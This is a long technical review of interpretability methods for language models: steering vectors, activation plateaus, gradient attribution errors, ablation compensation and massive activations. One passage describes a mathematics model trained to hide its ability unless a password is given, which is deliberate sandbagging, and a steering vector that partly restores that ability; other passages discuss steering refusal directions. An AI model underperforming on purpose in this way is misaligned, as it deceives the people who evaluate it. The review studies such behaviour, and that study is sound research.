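The exponential version of deep causal transcoding needs a value for R. If R is very small, the Jacobian dominates the fit and the mixing problem returns. If R is very large, the fit depends mostly on high-order derivatives, which are probably noisy.

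Mack and Turner choose the length of the push, R, by measuring where the linear approximation starts to fail. They draw random unit directions, use the Jacobian to predict the effect of a push of length R along each one, and compare the predictions with the actual effects. They set R to the length at which the total squared error reaches a target value. They reason that a gate has to be nonlinear to remove interference, so the meaningful computation should happen at lengths where the response is noticeably nonlinear. In the threshold example, a small target error would put R slightly above 0.95, in the range where the features have the largest effect.

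The same target error, 0.5, worked for a span of ten layers in several models with around 7 billion parameters. But the procedure assumes that the important gates all open at about the same length. In one model with altered safety training, it gave a length of 0.21, which was too short to have a meaningful effect, so Mack and Turner had to multiply it by four.

They also compared the three versions by how far the best vector from each shifted a chat model's opening word on new prompts. The exponential and quadratic versions both scored about 8, and the linear version scored about −6. Mack and Turner conclude that a model's features are not orthogonal. However, a linear variant that compresses the target layer to 32 random dimensions before the decomposition also scored about 8. Its input directions are just as orthogonal as those of the full linear version, so orthogonality alone cannot explain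 the full version's lower score.

Another test used a mathematics model that other researchers had trained to hide its ability unless the prompt contained a password. The model answered 3% of questions correctly without the password and 65% with it. Mack and Turner trained 512 vectors on eight questions and chose the one that performed best on another 32. On 100 new questions, this vector raised accuracy without the password to 23%. The vector restored part of a real, hidden ability, but it may or may not resemble whatever the model uses to detect the password.

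### Hundreds of vectors for one behaviour

Orthogonal vectors can have the same effect, so an effect need not belong to only one direction. In 2024, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found orthogonal vectors that make Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat write code. They added the original MELBO vector at layer 8 and recorded the average activation at layer 16 on one prompt. Then they trained a second vector to produce the same average, removing any component along the first vector after every training step to keep the two orthogonal. They repeated the process for more vectors, keeping each new one orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

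The process produced 1,558 vectors, out of a possible 2,048, before the remaining ones shrank to zero. Roughly the first 800 made the model write code, even on prompts unrelated to programming. Most of these produced Python, and a few produced other languages, such as JavaScript. Later vectors were less reliable, and most of those beyond about the 1,030th did not produce code.

The new vectors had lengths of around 20, compared with 7 for the original, but the training did not penalise length, so shorter versions may exist.

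Searches also find many effective directions for behaviors other than coding. Mack and Turner found many loosely correlated vectors that change whether a chat model refuses. Ablating the average of these vectors worked better than ablating the best single one, but adding the average did not work better than adding the best one. They suggest that the model normally uses one main direction, but that adding one of many secondary directions can produce a similar result.

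### One direction with inert additions?

Perhaps the simplest explanation for the code vectors is that later layers respond to a single direction, g. Each vector would then be a noisy copy of one feature, with a small component along g and a large component that the later layers ignore.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general version of this idea. Let J be the Jacobian from the steering layer to the output, and suppose it sends some nonzero vector v₀ to zero. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v₀ to a steering vector v does not change its effect on the output to first order. The same is true of any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect, and we cannot tell from behaviour alone which of them represents the concept.

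This is correct for small pushes on a single prompt. But the Jacobian changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector has no effect on any prompt only if every one of these Jacobians maps it to zero, and the proof doesn't show that such a vector exists. The ambiguity also matters less when a search fixes the length of its vectors. A component that the Jacobian maps to zero uses up length without adding to the effect, so the best vector in a linear search never contains one.

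Venkatesh and Kurapath also ran experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They steered the models towards five traits, including formality and politeness, and then added a random vector orthogonal to the steering vector. Classifiers gave the resulting text nearly the same scores with and without the addition. But the random vector had length 1, while the steering vector was an unscaled difference between average activations, so the addition may have been small compared with the steering vector.

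When the two vectors had equal lengths and the change in token scores was measured directly, the orthogonal addition had a large effect. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the scores by a distance of 43.7, and the addition moved them by a further 40.9. In Llama, the addition moved the scores 54% to 84% as far as steering did, depending on the trait.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores even more, by 57.8 for formality in Qwen. But replacing a vector with an orthogonal one of equal length is a change √2 times as large as adding the orthogonal one. In a model equally sensitive to all these directions, adding should therefore have about 0.71 times the effect of replacing. The ratio was 0.71 for formality and between 0.67 and 0.73 for Qwen's other four traits, so these numbers are poor evidence that the model ignores most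 directions.

Their estimate of how many directions have no effect on the output has a different weakness. It counts the directions along which activations hardly vary, but later layers may still amplify those directions strongly.

A short calculation tests whether a single direction g could be responsible for the code vectors' effect. The squared cosines between g and any set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1. If 800 vectors had equal cosines with g, each cosine could be at most 1/√800, or 0.035, so a vector of length 20 would extend at most 0.7 along g. These vectors do make the model write code. If g is responsible, g alone should do so at a length of 0.7, a tenth of the length of the MELBO vector. In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of 0.022 with g, so at least one in about 18 random vectors of length 20 should also extend far enough along g to make the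 model write code. Both predictions seem unlikely and would be easy to check.

Averages provide more direct evidence. If only the component along g mattered, the average of 20 code vectors would work as well as each vector does individually, because averaging leaves that component unchanged. But Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found that the model gave its ordinary reply with the average. Averaging 20 orthogonal vectors of length 20 produces a vector of length 4.5, and when they scaled such averages back up, the model wrote code again. The length of the whole vector evidently matters, not just its component along one direction.

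### Many features, or many entrances to one circuit?

The opposite explanation is that the model has many separate features for code. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner suggest that this might be useful in superposition, where a common concept has to combine with many others, because the model could use whichever code direction interfered least with the rest of the activation. They doubt, however, that this would require 800 directions. Mack and Turner mention another possibility, that the directions represent narrower concepts with subtle differences. The mixture of programming languages partly fits this, but most of the vectors produced Python.

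The scaled averages are a problem for this explanation too. A scaled average of 20 vectors has a length of 20 but extends only 4.5 along each of them, and the individual vectors that Goldman-Wetzler and Turner shortened to 7 no longer worked. If each vector were a separate feature with its own threshold, the average should not reach any of the thresholds. But it still works, as though the model responded to any long enough vector within a large region of the space. The evidence is informal and applies best to code. With vectors that made the model pose science problems, scaled averages sometimes had an entirely different effect.

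A third explanation also fits a large region of this kind. Later layers may contain one circuit for writing code, which many different changes at layer 8 can activate. Layers 9 to 16 are nonlinear, so they can turn orthogonal inputs into nearly parallel outputs. One reader of the experiment checked this on a new prompt and found that different code vectors produced very similar activations at layer 16, while random vectors produced much less similar ones. Training had selected the code vectors for this similarity on a different prompt, so the check shows that the similarity carries over to a new one.

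Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced such circuits for vectors that steer refusal. They made one vector by subtracting average activations, one by training it to make chosen responses more likely, and one by training it on contrasting pairs of responses. The three vectors acted at the same layer but pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42.

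For each vector, they estimated how much every connection between the model's attention heads and MLPs contributed to the steering. They then kept the most important connections and reset the others to their values without steering. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, keeping about a tenth of the connections retained 85% of the effect. The circuits for different vectors overlapped by around 90% or more, as a share of the smaller circuit.

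Circuits can overlap without having the same function, so Cheng and colleagues also swapped them. They steered with one vector but let it act only through the circuit they had found for another, and most of the effect remained. Random circuits with twice as many connections retained less than 10% of the effect. This is good evidence that different vectors can act through the same later components.

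This finding is weaker evidence that the vectors enter the circuit in different ways, because they already have something in common. Their cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42 are far above the roughly 0.02 typical of random directions in these models. Cheng and colleagues could also set at least 85% of a vector's entries to zero without losing most of its effect, and the remaining entries were in the same places in different vectors more often than expected by chance. The shared part may drive the circuit, and the rest may matter little. Their study covers one behaviour, at one layer in each model.

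If many inputs led to one output, the output directions that deep causal transcoding pairs with vectors that have similar effects should be more alike than the input directions. But in the one trained transcoder where Mack and Turner compared the two for refusal, the output directions were on average less alike.

Orthogonality does not establish how many mechanisms are involved. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that intervening on one direction can affect another that is orthogonal to it. Tracing the circuits that the code vectors act through would be a better test than comparing the vectors' angles. The code vectors can share a much smaller common component than the vectors of Cheng and colleagues, so finding that they act through a common circuit would be stronger evidence that many separate directions can activate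 the same circuit. Tracing the circuit the model uses when it writes code without steering would then show whether it normally uses any of those directions.

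## How much of a large effect is due to norms and nonlinearities?

The size of a direction's effect depends partly on the norm, or length, of the activation that a researcher perturbs, which has little to do with features. In the Power Steering experiments on Qwen3-8B, MLP outputs had norms of roughly 5 to 15 in early layers and 100 to 700 in late ones, about a 50-fold difference. With a fixed steering length of 10, vectors from early layers often made the text incoherent, while vectors from late layers looked weak. Scaling each vector to 0.35 times the norm of the residual-stream activation at its layer mostly fixed both problems.

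Relative length matters because transformers normalise their activations. Before an attention module or MLP reads the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales the activation to a standard length. In the version called RMSNorm, the module receives

√n · h/‖h‖,

where n is the number of dimensions, and a fixed factor then multiplies each coordinate. (LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, also subtracts the average of the entries first.) A small push δ changes this input by about

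√n · δ⊥/‖h‖,

where δ⊥ is the part of δ at right angles to h. Doubling the norm of h therefore halves the effect of the same push on the module's input. For example, a push of length 10 at right angles to h turns an activation of norm 20 by 27 degrees, but turns one of norm 500 by only 1 degree. An early layer can have large singular values in its Jacobian partly because its activations are short, so comparing singular values between layers is misleading unless the researcher corrects for this.

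Adding a vector usually changes the norm of the activation as well as its direction, and either change could affect the output. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) describes how to separate these effects by comparing steering methods that rotate the activation by the same angle but differ in whether they restore its original norm.

### Activation plateaus

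Even at one layer, doubling a perturbation does not reliably double its effect. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, reasoned that a network with superposition must suppress interference between its features, so small perturbations of an ordinary activation should barely change later layers. They tested this in GPT-2 small by taking an activation from early in the network, at the last token of a short text, and rotating it in random directions. The output hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output changed as soon as the rotation began.

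The flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel suggest that a random push adds thousands of inactive features, each in an amount too small to pass a threshold. But they warn that the result may have a simpler explanation, since it mainly shows that GPT-2 behaves differently on activations it would not normally produce.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took a model's activations for two prompts after the first layer and moved from one to the other in a straight line. When the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" instead of "very", the output stayed almost constant, jumped, and then stayed almost constant again. When the prompts had similar meanings, the output changed at a nearly steady rate. In Qwen2 and OLMo models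 with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while untrained models had almost none. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

*Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) later traced the plateaus to the MLPs. It repeated the interpolation in GPT-2 Large while holding either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs fixed at their averages. Fixing the attention outputs made little difference, but fixing the MLP outputs eliminated the plateaus. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. LayerNorm did not seem to be essential, because the curves were almost the same in a version of the model without it. But that version began as an ordinary GPT-2 Large, so its MLPs may have taken over something LayerNorm used to do.

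Shinkle and Heimersheim also found that the MLPs' Jacobians had much larger entries at the boundary than on the plateaus. A large Jacobian may therefore mean only that the activation is near a boundary, which many directions would cross. This would fit with Power Steering working best on prompts where the model was balanced between two behaviours, such as complying and refusing. The boundary may be meaningful, but the direction that crosses it soonest on one prompt need not be a feature.

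Because of plateaus, a comparison between directions also depends on the length of the push. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) avoided choosing a single length by recording the length at which later activations changed fastest. This averaged about 21 for pushes towards other real activations and about 26 for pushes towards random points with matching covariance. A test at length 23 would probably have found a large difference between the two, while tests at 10 or 40 would have found a much smaller one.

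Pushing an activation towards a target has a different confound, because pushes towards more distant targets tended to reach the jump later. Giglemiani and colleagues compared two kinds of artificial activation built from SAE latents, one of which also copied the angles between the latents in real activations. Pushes towards the kind that copied the angles seemed much more like pushes towards real activations, but the gap between the two kinds narrowed once the step size was relative to the distance. Both kinds had weaker plateaus around them than real activations did, so a plausible list of active latents is evidently not enough to make later layers as stable around an artificial activation as they are around a real one.

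### Random directions as a baseline

The choice of random control has repeatedly changed conclusions about GPT-2 small. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in the model's residual stream with SAE reconstructions. This changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as substituting random points at the same distance from the original activations. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological because they seemed to damage something the model depended on.

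Those random points were isotropic, meaning equally likely to lie in any direction. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose ten of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small accounted for 90% of the variance. The difference between two activations would then have, on average, 90% of its squared length in those ten dimensions, while an isotropic vector would have 1.3%. If later layers respond mainly to the directions along which activations vary most, an isotropic vector is a weak comparison even when its length is the same.

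Heimersheim and Mendel found that pushes in isotropic directions were much less disruptive than pushes towards random points with the same covariance as real activations. They used the covariance-matched pushes as their control, and pushes towards real activations changed the output sooner. They expected the difference between two real activations to contain a couple of hundred features, so they took this result as evidence that the model is especially sensitive to features.

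Two months later, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) identified a flaw in this comparison in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. A push from the activation x towards a target y is a multiple of y − x, so it removes part of x as it adds part of y. Removing what the model has already computed may be harmful whatever y is. They therefore built "mixture" directions by subtracting one activation from another, neither of which was x. One version used real activations, and the other used random draws with the same covariance as real ones.

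On about 2 million tokens, pushes that subtracted x had larger average effects than mixtures. Real and random mixtures had nearly the same effect, so the apparent sensitivity to real directions largely disappeared. Lee and Heimersheim attribute this apparent sensitivity to the subtraction of x, although it is not obvious why that would favour real targets when pushes toward real and random targets both subtracted x. Heimersheim later added a note to the original report saying he was less confident in the result.

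The SAE errors also looked less unusual against the new baseline. At layer 6, they had nearly the same effect as random mixtures, although the match was worse at some other layers. Most of what had seemed pathological was therefore a difference between isotropic vectors and vectors that resemble the variation in real activations.

Some of the effect of SAE latents remained. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along the directions of latents that were inactive in the text. For every SAE they tested, these directions were more disruptive on average than isotropic random ones. Whether they were also more disruptive than random mixtures depended on the SAE. Directions from SAEs that used fewer latents per token had larger effects.

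End-to-end SAEs are trained so that their reconstructions preserve the model's output, but their directions did not have larger effects than those of ordinary SAEs. Among SAEs with around 30 active latents per token, the basic end-to-end version had the directions with the smallest effects. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that its directions may be closer to isotropic. They also caution that the comparison may be unfair, since an end-to-end SAE preserves more of the model's performance with the same number of latents. Still, the result shows that a dictionary can preserve the output well without containing the directions that change it most.

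Later work supports Gurnee's suspicion that SAE errors are systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstructed the same contexts poorly. The errors could therefore contain features that the SAE missed, but their structure does not make them more disruptive than a suitable random baseline.

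### Gradients and finite changes

Researchers often use gradients to estimate effects that would take too long to measure one by one. Attribution patching, for example, estimates what would happen if one component's activation a changed to its value on another prompt, a + δ. If M is an output score, the true effect is M(a + δ) − M(a), and the estimate is ∇M·δ. The error is

½ δᵀHδ + (terms of third order and higher),

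where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured this error in language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task.

The curvature that causes errors in gradient estimates is mostly downstream of the component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimates using the activation function's curvature made them far worse. A researcher therefore can't tell whether a gradient is trustworthy by checking that the perturbed neuron is in a nearly linear range.

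These errors can change which components look important. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect on a task about people's names but 27th by its gradient. The gradient underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4. In an earlier test on connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that gradients instead overestimated effects by a factor of about two on average and explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects.

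Zhang and Wang propose checking each estimate by dividing the second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, by the first-order estimate. The misranked head had a ratio of 1.32, which means the second-order term was larger than the estimate. Their warning threshold is 0.3. Adding the second-order term usually improves the estimate, but it can overshoot when δ is long. On the names task in Pythia-410M, adding it increased the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%.

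The accuracy of these estimates in one model is a poor guide to their accuracy in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots and found that the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.95 in one and 0.09 in the other. But the errors can be predictable within a single model and task. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in an example on GPT-2, and that each component tended to have similar errors on different prompts. They measured the true effects on some prompts and used them to correct the estimates on others, which reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a task about completing facts.

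Attention is a simple case where a gradient misses a large effect. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight proportional to the exponential of its score, and the weights sum to 1. If a token's weight is 0.001, a small increase in its score adds almost nothing, but raising the score by log(1/0.001), or about 6.9, brings the weight to about one half. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a learned direction can reach such a threshold even where replacing the whole activation with a real one does not. A large finite effect can therefore come from a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs and that the gradient does not reveal.

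### Compensation after ablation

Small effects can mislead too, because other components may compensate for an ablated one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this compensation is already present before the ablation, although researchers have usually described it as self-repair, with backup components switching on in response to damage.

Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the score of an answer and a later neuron responds by subtracting 3, for a net contribution of 7. If the first neuron is removed, the later one no longer subtracts 3, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10. This smaller drop can be mistaken for the later neuron repairing part of the damage.

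Ahmad and colleagues tested this by having four language models judge statements of fact, and false versions of them, as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The experimenters gradually changed the signal in these core neurons, using a dose λ that is 1 for the neuron's normal value on a statement, −1 for its value on the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. They measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the correct verdict at different doses.

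The contributions of 68 directions changed roughly in a straight line with the dose, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two other doses fairly well. If a backup component switched on after damage, its contribution should instead stay constant until the signal became weak enough, and then rise. The contributions of 52 directions became more helpful as the core signal weakened, as the example predicts. The other 16 directions reinforced the core signal and weakened along with it.

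This is good evidence for standing opposition in these models, although the experimenters chose the later directions because they promoted or suppressed words such as "true" and "false". They also checked the names task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the same pattern. Normalisation could also produce compensation, because removing a vector from the residual stream can shorten the stream, and normalisation then amplifies everything that remains. Ahmad and colleagues found that this explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined.

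Their dose scale also reveals a problem with ordinary ablations. If a neuron's value is a on one statement and a′ on its opposite, setting it to v gives a dose of

λ = (a + a′ − 2v)/(a′ − a).

Suppose the values are 4 and 6. Setting the neuron to its average value of 5 removes the difference between the statements, since λ = 0. Setting it to zero gives λ = 5 on the first statement and λ = −5 on the second, so an experimenter who meant to delete the signal would instead multiply it by five on both statements and reverse it on the second. A large effect from ablating to zero may therefore reflect an extreme value rather than missing information.

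### Outliers that carry no concept

The most dramatic example is massive activations, a few entries in a network's activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They usually appear at fixed positions in the vector and at tokens with little meaning, such as the first token or a full stop. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which setting these entries to zero severely damaged language models, but setting them to their average values made almost no difference. The models therefore depend on the entries being large, but hardly at all on how they vary between inputs. Almost any definition of a feature as a variable would exclude them, despite their large effect.

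An attention head's weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. One function of massive activations is to create a token that can absorb most of the weight in such cases. That token's contribution to the head's output is then nearly constant. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that massive activations did not appear in a GPT-2 model trained with an explicit constant term in its attention.

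Fahradyan and colleagues connect massive activations with another kind of stability. A neuron that computes max(0, w·x + b) switches on or off at the boundary where w·x + b = 0, and the distance from x to this boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. If one entry of x is huge and the neuron gives it enough weight, that entry dominates the sum, and small changes to the other entries cannot move x across the boundary. In a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the four largest entries almost quadrupled their measure of how many boundaries lay near an input. It also cut accuracy from 63% to 26%, while zeroing four random entries left accuracy unchanged.

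That control is weaker than it looks, because zeroing a huge entry moves the activation much further than zeroing an ordinary one. But the finding could plausibly explain why the damage is so general. If massive activations help keep ordinary inputs away from neuron boundaries, removing them could make the network more sensitive to perturbations in many other directions. Shinkle and Heimersheim found more of these boundaries at the transitions between activation plateaus, so massive activations may also contribute to plateaus, though neither experiment tests this directly.

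Massive activations can also distort the baselines and scores used to study features. In one vision model, a single direction accounted for 96% of the variance in activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE left only 1.3% of this model's total variance unexplained, but 34% of the variance outside that direction. A random baseline that matches the covariance would have, on average, 96% of its squared length along the same direction, so researchers would learn little from it about how the network responds to other typical perturbations. Removing the dominant direction before constructing the baseline would make the comparison more informative.

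Single weights can have equally large effects. A super weight is an individual parameter whose removal ruins a model, often because it helps produce a massive activation (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, 2026). In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed previously identified super weights in OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 9.6 to about 42,000. Its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions fell much less, from 73% to 61%, so the apparent size of an effect can depend on the measure.

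A weight's size does not explain its importance. In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the weights with the largest magnitudes and found no measurable effect. They also tested whether training super weights was a good way to teach a model something new. In the smaller OLMo-1B, training only the 4,096 weights they had ranked highest reduced accuracy on the science questions from 61% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer increased it to 64%. Removing a super weight shows that the rest of the network depends on it, but does not show that the weight holds any particular knowledge.

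### Controls for a claim of large effect

The most useful controls resemble the tested direction in as many ways as possible except for the property under test. The table lists four controls, and each rules out a different explanation.

| Control | What it shares with the tested direction | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random direction | Length | Any push this long has the same effect |
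| Difference between two unrelated activations | Length and typical variation of activations | Any realistic push this long has the same effect |
| Direction from the same examples with shuffled labels | Length, examples and method | The examples or method produce the effect without the concept |
| Random direction scaled to change unrelated outputs equally | Amount of general disruption | The effect is a result of general damage |

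*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested steering vectors made from contrasting examples against three of these controls: random vectors of equal length, shuffled labels, and equal disruption of unrelated prompts. Over 109 combinations of settings, the steering vectors shifted behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while all three controls produced shifts near zero. This is strong evidence that the effect was specific to the steering vectors' directions, though the paper notes that it does not show that any of them is the model's unique representation of a behaviour.

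*SteerCheck* (2026) makes a shuffled-label control by randomly reversing the sign of each difference between paired examples before averaging them. If all the differences are nearly the same vector, reversing some of them shortens the average but barely changes the line it lies on. After rescaling, the control could be almost the same as the tested direction or its opposite. Reporting the angle between the two would reveal this.

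An unsupervised search such as MELBO has no labels to shuffle, so a control that matches the disruption to unrelated prompts is especially useful. The experimenter would lengthen random mixtures until they changed the outputs on unrelated prompts as much as the learned vector did, then compare the effects on the behaviour of interest. The comparison should use prompts that were not used in the search.

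These comparisons should cover a range of lengths, stated relative to the activation's norm, because a single length can fall on a plateau for one direction and beyond it for another. If the directions were ranked by gradient, the experimenter also needs to measure finite effects, including for some low-ranked directions. For ablations, gradually varying the replacement between values from two real inputs can reveal compensation, if the experimenter measures changes in both later components' contributions and the final output.

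## Does the network respond to candidate features differently from mixtures of them?

A direction can outperform every random control and still be a blend of several features. To rule this out, an experimenter has to compare the direction with blends. In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel conjectured that pushing along one feature should disturb the output sooner than pushing along a mixture of 99% that feature and 1% something else. In 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a version of this idea by comparing pairs of candidate directions with mixtures of each pair.

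### Why a network might favour single features

The idea comes from a theory of how networks could compute with features in superposition. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study features that are either on or off, with only a few on for any input. They count feature k as represented with interference ε if some vector r_k satisfies

|r_k·h − f_k| < ε

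for every input, where h is the activation and f_k is 1 when the feature is on and 0 when it is off. With ε = 0.1, an inactive feature can read as anything between −0.1 and 0.1.

One layer of neurons can compute many logical combinations of such features, such as "A and B", but its outputs contain interference too. Over many layers, the error could grow exponentially. If each layer tripled it, an error of 0.01 would reach 0.81 after four layers, and features that are on would no longer be distinguishable from features that are off.

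Hänni and colleagues solve this by adding an error-correction layer after every computing layer. The correction layer reads each feature and, for each one that is on, writes +1 or −1 to a random set of neurons. It then rounds every neuron's value to the nearest whole number, so 1.2 becomes 1. These layers let a deep network with d neurons per layer compute with roughly d^1.5 features.

Rounding erases a push that adds a little to many features, but a push of the same length along one feature can exceed the threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this property feature-specific error correction and consider it necessary for computing in superposition. But the theorem shows only that such layers are sufficient, not that every network needs them. It also assumes on-off features that are rarely active, and Hänni and colleagues say real networks may have other kinds of features.

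### Measuring the response to a mixture

The main experiment perturbs the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B at layer 2 and measures how far the activation moves at the second-to-last layer. To keep the norm constant, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotate the activation h towards a direction by an angle α:

h(α) = cos α · h + sin α · ‖h‖ · d⊥,

where d⊥ is the unit vector along the part of the direction that is at right angles to h. They use the last token of 30 short web texts and take the median response. For small angles the activation stays on its plateau and the response is weak. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest one at which the response exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum response of the less responsive direction, so that both directions can reach it.

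They then repeat the measurement for mixtures,

d(φ) = cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂,

where φ runs from 0 (only d₁) to 90 degrees (only d₂). The two directions have to be orthogonal for this, so the procedure removes any overlap between them. To avoid distorting contrastive directions (the differences between averages over matched texts) too much, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use only pairs whose cosine similarity is already below 0.1.

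If α₁ and α₂ are the breaking angles for the two directions alone, the breaking angle α for a mixture should satisfy

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

This is the equation of a superellipse, a curve that is a circle at p = 2 and approaches a square as p increases. The experimenters fit p to the measured angles. For a wealth direction and a gender direction, the best fit was p = 2.40.

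### What the exponent means

Suppose both directions break the plateau at the same angle. In an equal mixture, cos φ and sin φ are both 1/√2, and the equation gives

sin α / sin α₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

At p = 2 this ratio is 1, so the mixture needs a push of the same length as either direction alone. At p = 2.3 the mixture needs a push about 5% longer, and at p = 3 about 12% longer. In the limit of infinite p, each direction has an independent threshold, as in the example of two features with thresholds at 0.95, and the mixture needs a push 41% longer.

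With an exponent of 2, the response cannot single out a large set of features, because it depends only on a quadratic form, vᵀAv, where v is the push and A is a fixed matrix. Like the Jacobian, such a matrix has too few special directions for features in superposition. Even without superposition, a mixture can have a larger effect than a feature. If three orthogonal features have sensitivities of 3, 2 and 1, an equal mixture of the first two has a sensitivity of √6.5, or about 2.5, which is greater than that of the third feature. If all the sensitivities were equal, every direction would have the same effect.

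The exponent doesn't measure how sensitive the network is to either direction, because the equation divides each one by its own breaking angle. Two directions with small effects can therefore have a higher exponent (p = 3) than two with huge effects (p = 2).

### Results in language models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared three kinds of candidate direction with three kinds of control. The candidates were 33 contrastive directions (14 for concepts such as age and sentiment, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages), the 33 most active latents of an SAE, and directions found by MELBO, the search for large downstream effects. The controls were random directions, averages of 30 differences between unrelated texts, and principal components, the orthogonal directions along which activations vary most.

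| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra push for an equal mixture, at the median p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 5% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.3% |

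The contrastive result held in five more models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. It also held for perturbations at later layers, for other measures of the response, for thresholds half or twice as high, and for activations from Chinese text and computer code. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout. When the experimenters gradually rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

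The evidence for the other candidates is weaker. The SAE result comes from one model and from unusually active latents, which may not be typical of the dictionary. The interval for MELBO almost reaches 2 and overlaps the intervals for all three controls.

A difference of 3% to 5% is small, but it could be larger for mixtures of many directions. The experiment did not test larger mixtures, but if the same exponent applied to them, an equal blend of 100 directions would need a push 35% longer at p = 2.3. The median error of the fitted curves was below 2% in every condition, and for the wealth and gender pair it was 1.2%. Errors of this size are a sizeable part of a 3% to 5% difference, so averages over hundreds of pairs are better evidence than the exponent for any single pair.

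A network with a purely quadratic response can also produce an exponent p above 2 for some pairs. If two directions cause partly opposite changes at the later layer, their mixture has a smaller effect than either one alone. A cosine similarity of −0.09 between the two changes is enough to give p = 2.3 for an equal mixture, and a similarity of +0.09 gives about 1.8. These deviations should average out over arbitrary pairs, and the controls suggest that they do. But contrastive directions have a fixed sign, such as from English to French, and the experiment mixes them only with that sign, so their deviations may not average out. Repeating each mixture with one direction reversed would help distinguish cancellation from a threshold. Cancellation would become reinforcement and push p below 2, while a threshold that worked the same way for both signs would keep p above 2.

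### A toy model with known features

Nobody knows the true features of Gemma-2-9B, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried the method on a small network whose features they knew. The network comes from Vaintrob's *A tale of three theories* (2026). Its input is a long list of numbers, one per feature. Two are 1 and the rest are 0, with some noise added to every number. The network has to output the list without the noise, using a hidden layer with fewer neurons than there are features. The version they used had 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features.

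Pairs of true features had exponents of 3 to 3.4, which were highest when there were the most features per neuron. In the network with 8,192 features, pushes along single features broke the plateau at lengths of about 4.1 to 4.3. A push along an equal mixture broke it at 4.7, and one along a typical random direction at 5.9. Rotating the directions away from the features again lowered the exponent p towards 2.

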